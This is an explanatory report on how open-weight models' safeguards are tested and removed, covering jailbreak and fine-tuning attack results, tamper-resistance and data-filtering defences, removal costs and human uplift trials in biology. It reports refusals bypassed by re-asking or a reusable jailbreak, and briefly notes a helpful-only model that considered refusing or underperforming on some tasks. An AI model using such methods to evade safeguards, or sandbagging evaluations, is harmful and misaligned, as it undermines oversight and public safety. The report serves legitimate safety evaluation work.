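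The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar result from SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology. The differences probably come from how the tasks are worded. A task that looks like ordinary technical work may never trigger a refusal, and on such tasks the safety gap can be close to zero even if the model is dangerous.

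The evidence on biology is less clear. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but the test did not check whether the answers were right. It therefore gives no estimate of how much GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed would help someone in biology, let alone what the model could do after training on biology.

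The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on longer simulated attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards largely did not interfere with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, mostly when asked to figure out how a compiled program works, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times. They made no special effort to bring out more ability, so they think their results slightly understate what the open-weight models can do.

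Small choices can affect how much "slightly" means. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.AI, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. The prompt added only a few lines of formatting instructions, with no training or extra tools. The gpt-oss study suggests that special training in cybersecurity may add little to a model that already has strong general training, but it covers only one model from 2025. AISI could not tell whether the models got stuck in the simulated attacks because they lacked security skill or because they lost track of a long task. More security training would be more likely to help in the first case.

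In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their findings on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that the safeguards again did not stop the model from attempting attacks. The tests again did not include an altered version of the model. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their usual cybersecurity tests.

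Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, so differences of a few points may partly reflect how the test was set up. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

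A year earlier, gpt-oss and o3 had both failed every cyber range they attempted without hints. Those ranges were different, so the scores can't be compared directly, but an open-weight model that sometimes completes a 32-step attack is now capable enough to matter. OpenAI's reassuring cybersecurity result therefore does not apply to models like Kimi K3.

Independent researchers have mostly measured how easily refusals fail. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested a later Kimi model for FAR.AI without altering its weights. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% when the researchers used a single reusable jailbreak. These results show that the model can be made to comply, but they don't measure how much better it would become at a dangerous task after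 retraining. Young's tests of ablated models don't measure this either, because they used general benchmarks.

Z.AI helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which in November 2026 called worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary. But when Z.AI released GLM-5.2 five months earlier, it had published no results on cybersecurity benchmarks or on safeguards, according to CAISI.

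Outside testers have had better access to some closed models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's model, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It found no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models. It also found that an early version without the external filters rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, and OpenAI then supplied one that refused them all. A developer of an open-weight model could give outside testers the same access before publishing the weights. Fixing refusals late would protect much less for an open-weight model, so the developer would have to base its release decision mostly on the results from the version without safeguards.

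## Measuring how hard the safeguards are to remove

When evaluators test a model without its refusals, they assume that the attacker already has such a version. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to make one. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only hope to increase that effort.

Removing a model's refusals takes some of an attacker's money and time, which leaves less for the harmful task and so reduces their marginal uplift. Evading a provider's safeguards has the same effect, but refusals only have to be removed once. An attacker who downloads a variant that somebody else has made skips this work, so the difficulty of removal doesn't reduce their uplift at all.

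A defence can also limit what the variant can do. It may make the model less capable from the start, cause removal to damage the model, or prevent the model from learning a dangerous subject. The variant is then less useful even to someone who obtains it without any effort.

### Refusing and not knowing

Effective dangerous capability is compliance multiplied by accuracy, and defences can aim to reduce either one. Some aim to make refusals durable, so that the model keeps declining harmful requests after an attacker has altered it. Others aim to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the pretraining text or by "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase something the model already knows.

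Evaluators check whether refusals are durable by measuring whether the altered model complies with requests, and whether knowledge is missing by measuring how accurately it answers. If a model lacks the knowledge, an attacker who removes its refusals must still find text on the subject and train the model on it.

### What to count

Most researchers measure resistance in training steps, each of which is one adjustment of the model's weights. A step can use a few examples or hundreds, so a thousand steps with 64 examples each involve eight times as much text as a thousand steps with 8. Counting examples or tokens avoids this problem but doesn't account for the size of the model. The computation needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of parameters, so training on the same text takes about ten times as much computation for a 70-billion-parameter model as for a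 7-billion-parameter one.

A cost in dollars is easier to compare with an attacker's budget, but computing prices change over time, and the figure leaves out skill and the work of collecting suitable training text. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether obtaining the training data would hinder attackers.

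A claim about a model's resistance to safeguard removal means little unless it specifies the attacker's skill, methods and budget. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points to the ratings for burglary-resistant safes, where a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The budget for attacking a model should include failed attempts, since few attackers will find the best training settings on the first try.

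Evaluators also have to check that the altered model is still useful. When Hossain and colleagues searched only for the highest harmfulness score, they got a version of Qwen3-8B that had lost most of its general knowledge. Counting that as a successful attack would make the model look easier to exploit than it is. A defence can also look better than it is if it damages the model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) notes that overwriting a model's weights with noise would make it highly tamper-resistant but useless. Evaluators therefore need to measure usefulness both after the developer adds the defence and after the attack.

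### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test models and defences under the same conditions. They started with 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama 3 model, each with defences that other researchers had added. They used nine attacks, including two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, several kinds of harmful fine-tuning, and one attack that altered a model's internal activity while the model ran.

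For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings. The researchers kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score, as long as the model lost no more than 10% of its original accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

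An attacker would not have needed the best method, since the different kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models. Larger size did not protect a model either, at least in a preliminary test with one kind of attack. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93 in that test, and its 8-billion-parameter counterpart reached 0.83.

The 10% limit is imprecise because the researchers used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions. For a model that gets 45% of them right, a 10% loss is 4.5 percentage points, and the margin of error on a single score is about 4 points. Testing both versions of the model on the same questions narrows that margin. Hossain and colleagues also found that when a model lost at least 10% on MMLU-Pro, it usually lost at least 10% on tests of conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions. A drop that large is therefore a good sign of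 broad damage, but a model that stays within the limit may still have lost a particular skill. For example, some of Young's ablated models kept their MMLU scores but became much worse at arithmetic.

The researchers then added seven published defences to each of three 8-billion-parameter models and repeated the attacks. On two of the models, four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, no better than guessing, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

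Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and mostly harmless examples. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster to resist this attack, the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The full-strength attack still raised the harmfulness of every model in this experiment to at least 0.82. Defences like these might protect a company that accidentally weakens a model's safeguards while adapting it, but they would do little to stop someone trying to remove the refusals.

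### Claims that failed on retesting

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) had done far better in its developers' own tests. Tamirisa and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to lose knowledge related to weapons. They then simulated a series of fine-tuning attacks and adjusted the weights so that the safeguard would still work afterwards. They reported that the resulting model resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

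The table gives their results in per cent. Guessing would score 25 on WMDP.

| Subject | WMDP, undefended | WMDP with TAR, before attack | WMDP with TAR, average after attack | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

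An earlier unlearning method had also brought the biology score close to chance, but the attacks raised it to an average of 64.9%. TAR seemed to be a large improvement, though it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. A second version of TAR, meant to protect refusals, was much less effective. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

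Qi and colleagues retested the biology version with the developers' code and published model. They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random elements of the training. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought accuracy back to about 45%. In the retest, the best of the five runs exceeded 60% accuracy for each attack, and the best run matters because a real attacker could try again after a failure.

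The original paper also reported an average over many attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same data. An average can hide a serious weakness, because an attacker would use the attack that works best. If 27 attacks left a model at 25% accuracy and one restored it to 70%, the average would be 26.6%, which looks like almost complete protection.

Qi and colleagues also doubted that the hazardous knowledge had been removed from the model. Its score largely recovered after they trained it on text that did not contain that knowledge and so could not have retaught it. With an early version of TAR, presenting the questions in a different format raised accuracy from chance to more than 45%. A later version fixed that fault but was too cautious with harmless biology questions. The researchers found similar problems in a second defence, RepNoise. Its developers had reported that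 it still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on 10,000 harmful examples, but training on just 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune a defended model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and another defence, SEAM, against two well-known attacks that need little compute and no further training. On one set of harmful requests, the stronger attack raised the success rate against an 8-billion-parameter model from 13% to 85% with neither defence, from 2% to 73% with SEAM, and from 5% to 26% with TAR. TAR therefore gave real protection in this test, though its developers had designed it to stop fine-tuning, which takes more compute.

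Kuo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of up to 96 variations worked on a given request, which overstates what a single attempt would achieve. Choosing ten variations in advance still gave about 85% of the full success rate on average. Their countermeasure reduced success rates by only 10–20%.

Developers of defences often report that a model withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In tests by outsiders, however, the best resistance that Casper and colleagues knew of was several hundred training steps, and models that resisted for long tended to lose general knowledge and fluency. The developers' figure for a new defence is best read as an upper limit until outsiders have tried to break the defence.

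### Keeping the knowledge out

Filtering the pretraining text has proved harder to undo than any safeguard developers have added afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with a filter for hazardous biology and some without. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then select which of these to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set.

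The filtered models did no worse on general tests. They did no better than chance on hazardous biology when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of specialist text, over ten times as much as the post-training defences in the same study withstood. Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid a post-training defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

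However, O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered model when it scored 50% on the standard WMDP biology questions, so the experiment doesn't establish how well a filter would hold up in a far more knowledgeable model. The 305 million tokens are also less than a thousandth of the text used in pretraining.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing text. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question along with the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking did not. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

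O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the text, a person can find it too, which limits the model's contribution. But a novice may need more help choosing and combining sources than finding them. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models. If it is, a filtered model with a search tool would be a worse assistant than an unfiltered one, even though both can read the same papers.

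The evidence so far suggests filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of science. Casper and colleagues report weaker results for narrow topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, since both depend on much the same knowledge. The details of the filter also matter, since OpenAI's partial filtering of gpt-oss's training text had little visible effect.

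### Pricing the removal of a filter

Tse and colleagues call filtering uniquely durable because nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned. An attacker can still teach the model that ability, and several studies from 2026 help estimate how hard that is.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two graphics processors for four attack runs, so one run takes at most about 10 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one graphics processor) and costs roughly $50. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that undoing the filter would cost less than $100, provided the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model.

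Maiwald and colleagues ran experiments on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly affected their performance on other tasks. Further training on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47–79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. Restoring that model took roughly 50 times as much computing as restoring one with 150 million parameters. Although larger models take more computing to restore, the researchers still judge filtering in these models to be moderately effective and not durable.

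Other researchers have tried to strengthen the filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, and describes filtering as the safer option while post-training safeguards remain weak. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter the data and also train the model, at regular intervals during pretraining, to become worse at predicting some of the removed text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and built models with up to about 1 billion parameters.

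Glarou and Jaggi then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make each model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. For their largest model, the attacker would need 0.10 million tokens after ordinary filtering, 0.23 million after token-level filtering and 2.09 million with their own method. Their method required 3 times as much text as ordinary filtering in the smallest model and 20 times as much in the largest, with little loss of general ability.

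These studies use different units. To convert them, the table assumes six operations per parameter for each token, a common rule of thumb, and the same processor efficiency as Maiwald and colleagues. One exaFLOP is a billion billion operations.

| What the developer did | Parameters | Fine-tuning text, in tokens | Computing, in exaFLOPs | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered out medicine | 1 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0006 | 2 seconds |
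| Filtered out medicine and suppressed it | 1 billion | 2.09 million | 0.013 | 40 seconds |
| Filtered out hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | 305 million | 13 | 10 hours |
| Filtered out viral proteins | 3 billion | About 1 billion | 14–24 | 12–20 hours |

The two experiments on filtered language models differ by a factor of 3,000 in the amount of text used, mostly because they measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one could. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge, and their largest attack used 305 million tokens. A result such as "20 times harder" therefore applies only within one experiment. If the same factor carried over to the *Deep Ignorance* models, it would raise the price of undoing the filter from about $50 to $1,000.

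### How much resistance would matter

Suppose a defence raises the compute needed to remove a model's refusals from 1 GPU-hour to 20. At an invented price of $3 an hour, the cost rises from $3 to $60. The developer could truthfully advertise a twentyfold improvement, but almost anyone able to do the work before could still afford it. If one person pays the $60 and shares the result with 1,000 others, the cost is about 6 cents per person.

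A search like TamperBench's, with 40 trials of 20 hours each, would cost $2,400. Many of the novices whom Clymer and colleagues consider, who have up to $30,000 to spend, could still afford that. To raise the original $3 cost to $30,000, a defence would have to make removal 10,000 times as expensive. For the attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, who has at least a million dollars for computing, it would have to make removal more than 300,000 times as expensive.

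Making a safeguard harder to remove also stops helping beyond a certain point. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost $6.3 million at $3 an hour. An attacker with the money and skill to build an equally good model would never pay more than that to remove a safeguard, and most attackers would look for another model long before the cost got that high. The defence adds almost nothing to the cost of doing harm if an equally capable open-weight model without it is available, or if the developer has published the base model and the attacker can fine-tune it.

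Skill and data may be bigger obstacles than computing. Two weeks of a specialist's time at $100 an hour would cost $8,000, far more than any of the training runs in the table. A defence that forced each attacker to hire a specialist could stop many novices. But once a specialist publishes a copy with the safeguards removed, nobody else needs to hire one. For novices, the time until a working variant appears in public might be a more useful measure than the price of removal. A delay of several months would give defenders time to prepare, and a better model might come out in the meantime, making the variant less attractive.

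Filtering the training data still offers some protection after someone publishes a copy of the model with only its refusals removed, because that copy no longer refuses requests but still lacks the dangerous knowledge. To estimate how much this protects against novices, evaluators can test two variants of the filtered model. One has only its refusals removed and represents what a novice can download soon after release. The other has also been trained on the missing subject and represents what a capable attacker can make. Once someone shares a copy of the second variant, evaluators also have to use it to estimate the novice's uplift.

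## Running trials with people

Marginal uplift depends on what people achieve with a model, so testing the model on its own cannot measure it. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody then knew whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Researchers can test this with a human uplift trial, in which they give some people a model and others an alternative, then compare their results on the same tasks.

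### From a model's answer to a person's success

Experts write benchmark questions in precise terms and include the details the answer depends on. A novice may leave out an important detail, or not notice that there is a problem to ask about. Novices also struggle to recognise a wrong answer, and even when the answer is right, they still have to do the physical work themselves.

A model can score highly on test questions and still give a novice only a small uplift. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of well-worded questions and 30% of badly worded ones, and a novice words 60% of their questions well. The novice gets a correct answer 66% of the time. If they manage to carry out half of the correct instructions, they complete 33% of the steps. Another novice, who is equally good at carrying out instructions but finds correct ones on the internet half of the time, completes 25%. The model's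 uplift is therefore 8 percentage points per step.

A benchmark score can also understate how much a model helps someone. A person can question a model for weeks, tell it what went wrong and compare its answers with those of other models, while most benchmarks allow only one question and one answer.

### Designing an uplift trial

Participants stand in for the attacker, so researchers have to decide which kind of attacker worries them most. The largest trials have used novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is the wrong group to focus on, because people with some expertise will benefit from AI before novices do. Its examples are the attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax attacks, none of which were carried out by novices. But novices are far more numerous, and a trial with them shows whether a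 model increases the number of people who could do harm.

Researchers then randomly divide the participants into groups, or arms, which differ only in the tools they may use. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one arm starts out much more skilled than another. The arm with AI normally keeps its internet access, as a real attacker would. Researchers have to block chatbots and AI summaries in search results for the internet-only arm.

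Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so some set harmless tasks that need similar skills, and others ask for a written plan that experts grade confidentially. Written plans can cover the dangerous subject itself but leave out the practical work.

The researchers should register the main outcome and the analysis before they see any results. Otherwise they could pick whichever outcome looks best. With five independent outcomes, each tested at the usual 5% level, a useless tool has a 23% chance of appearing to help with at least one. The people who assess the results should not know which arm each result came from. Participants always know whether they have a model, which may affect how hard they try.

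### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial so far (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked there for eight weeks. An independent statistician assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand.

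The five tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure out small volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The team used materials that do not cause disease, and designed the tasks so that none used the product of the one before. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

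The models ran without the providers' safety filters, but Hong and colleagues do not describe the models as helpful-only. Any remaining refusals probably mattered little here, since ordinary laboratory tasks rarely trigger them.

Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples and combined those from both arms into one set before anyone assessed them. The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants had received too little material to produce the amount of virus originally required, so the team later lowered that amount, before learning who had been in which arm.

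Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) completed the core tasks. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet-only group's rate has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result alone is compatible with either a large benefit or a large handicap from AI.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the AI arm, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet arm, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, a larger share of the AI arm reached the step. When the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.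 They had not planned this analysis, which weakens it, but it draws on far more information than nine successes.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference when successes were so rare. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of specialists and practised forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the internet arm's success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (the ratio of successes to failures), so a developer could not cite the result as proof that mid-2025 models gave novices no help.

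Even a clear result would not translate directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

### What held the novices back

Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the AI arm, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and people who used the models more were no better at growing cells. One explanation is that novices lacked tacit knowledge and could not get it from text.

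Bad advice also contributed to the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the AI arm's results on the DNA assembly task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). The task begins with choosing the right pieces of DNA and the right method, which takes no manual skill. Participants' notebooks showed that only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The original count had suggested that most people failed at the bench, because 56 of the 60 who requested materials had asked for the correct ones and only 12 then succeeded, but many had also requested wrong pieces.

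The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% (12 of 56) from the original count. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so the others might not have done as well with correct advice. If they had done as well, about 25 of the 77 would have succeeded instead of 12. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so they expect a new trial could find more uplift.

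Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a lack of laboratory experience is not much protection either, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's trial gives some support to this, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task the organisers had expected to depend heavily on a teacher.

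### Eight sets of questions at a computer

SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data for training them, found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology tasks that could be done entirely on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most of them did a single coding task under one of the two conditions.

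AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts scored 22.2%, and novices with only the internet scored 5.1%. Some of the lead over experts may come from extra time, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to an hour and a half.

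The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some participants were probably rejecting correct answers. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on many subjects, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found some of those questions posted online.

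Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards. This is the share whose written comments showed no sign of such difficulty, as judged by language models; nobody asked the participants directly. The same kind of automatic reading was prone to error, since it found model refusals in the comments of 22% of participants when they had no access to a model. The tasks were also technical questions from benchmarks, so the figure provides little evidence about how the safeguards would handle an openly malicious request.

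### How both results can be right

Zhang and colleagues' participants completed the task by giving a correct answer. Active Site's participants had to use the answer to produce living cells and working DNA, and they counted towards the main outcome only if they succeeded at three different tasks. Videos helped the internet arm with the practical work, which reduced the advantage AI could give.

The computer-based tasks also came with a clear question written by an expert, whereas novices in the laboratory had to work out what to ask. Novices in the AI arm first requested DNA assembly materials sooner than those in the internet arm, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

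One of Zhang and colleagues' own results fits this explanation. In a long virology task, they gave the human participants the scientific paper the task was based on. Those with AI scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, which was not a significant difference. AI may help novices most when they haven't yet found the right source. However, the researchers accidentally left out part of this task's instructions, so it is weaker evidence than the other tasks.

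The results are also statistically compatible. Active Site's estimate allows for an uplift of up to 2.6 times on a typical laboratory task, so AI could have doubled success in the laboratory while more than tripling it on the written questions. The result for the written questions also comes from only ten participants, and another ten might have gained more or less.

Neither study shows what removing refusals adds, because both compared AI with the internet. Neither compared a group using a model with its refusals intact to a group using the same model without them.

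### Developers' trials with helpful-only models

In January 2024, OpenAI ran an early trial comparing people who used GPT-4 and the internet with people who used the internet alone. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reports mild gains in the accuracy and completeness of the GPT-4 group's answers about biological threats. Eighteen months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven leading developers, with a current trial.

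Anthropic gave two groups of only 8 to 10 people each up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues note that the gains from access to Claude contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection.

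Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes the published trial design closest to the one needed for a model with its safeguards removed. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

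| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier trial | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Helpful-only Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Six other people had only the internet, and their protocols were significantly worse than those written with Mythos Preview. The best protocol from any group had two critical failures. People with Opus 4.6 did worse on average than people with the older Opus 4.5, who had four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours. Differences of about one failure may therefore be due to chance or trial conditions.

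No group used Mythos Preview with its refusals intact, so comparing the model with Opus 4.6 mixes the effect of removing refusals with the general improvement from one model to the next. Anthropic was trying to estimate the most the new model could do for an attacker, which did not require a group using a model that refuses.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, also from 2026, reports a trial in which seven chemists worked with a helpful-only version and three with the internet alone. The chemists with the model gained significantly, though three people are a very small comparison group. In a biological planning exercise, all five teams of three had the model, so there was no comparison group. Anthropic also noticed that its helpful-only version considered refusing or doing less than its best on a small fraction of tasks, but thinks this had little effect on its conclusions.

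In another exercise described in the same card, Anthropic addressed the problem of people using models badly by pairing each of six biologists with an expert in using language models. The pairs were asked to design protection for a crop against a hypothetical disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist outperformed all three pairs with a specialist in plant disease. A trial that includes only people who are new to AI may miss much of what a practised user could gain.

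These trials all concern biology or chemistry. A trial in cybersecurity would be easier in some respects, because participants can safely attack a practice network and a program can check whether they got in. But models can now carry out long stretches of an attack themselves, which leaves less for the participant to do.

### A trial with three arms

To measure what removing refusals adds for a person, researchers would assign similar people at random to the internet alone, to the internet with the aligned original, or to the internet with a helpful-only version of the same model. For an open-weight model, a well-made safety-removed variant should take the place of the helpful-only version, since that is what an attacker would use. The trial then gives three differences:

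| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Aligned original minus internet | Help that the released model gives despite its refusals |
| Helpful-only minus aligned original | Help that the refusals were holding back |
| Helpful-only minus internet | All the help that the unrestricted model gives |

Participants given the aligned original should be free to try jailbreaks, as attackers would. A fourth arm using the best other available model would show how much the variant adds to what attackers already have.

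Harmless stand-in tasks cause a problem here that the existing trials could ignore. If the original model never refuses to help someone grow ordinary cells, two of the arms have in effect the same tool, and the trial will find no difference between them however well the model refuses dangerous requests. Researchers could set written tasks on the dangerous subject itself, under tight security, as Anthropic does. They could also train the original model to refuse the harmless task, as Nikolić and colleagues did with school mathematics, and give the third arm a copy with that refusal removed. The second option is safer, but the artificial refusals may be easier or harder to get around than real ones.

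### How many people it takes

The number of people needed in each arm depends on the two success rates, p₁ and p₂:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which is called the trial's power. For success rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 432 people, and a slightly more exact version, used in the table, gives 435. The table's first three rows use the success rates of the invented attacker from the earlier comparison of baselines.

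| Success with the alternative | Success with the variant | People in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (internet) | 40% | 32 |
| 12% (aligned original) | 40% | 38 |
| 36% (best other model) | 40% | 2,311 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,319 |

A few dozen people are enough to detect a large effect. Detecting a small advantage over a good alternative takes thousands of people, and so does detecting a doubled success rate on a task that almost everyone fails.

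With 435 people in each of three arms, the trial needs 1,305 participants, more than eight times as many as Active Site had. If they all attended 39 four-hour sessions, they would spend about 204,000 hours in the laboratory. At the $28 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid for written tasks, wages alone would cost $5.7 million. Testing all three pairs of arms also increases the risk of a false positive. A standard correction for this raises the number to about 580 in each arm, unless the researchers name one comparison in advance as the main one.

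Even small trials can take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory. SecureBio had less than three weeks to test GPT-6.2 Astra, too little time for an eight-week trial. A developer could run the trial on an earlier model instead, but would then have to judge how much the new model had improved.

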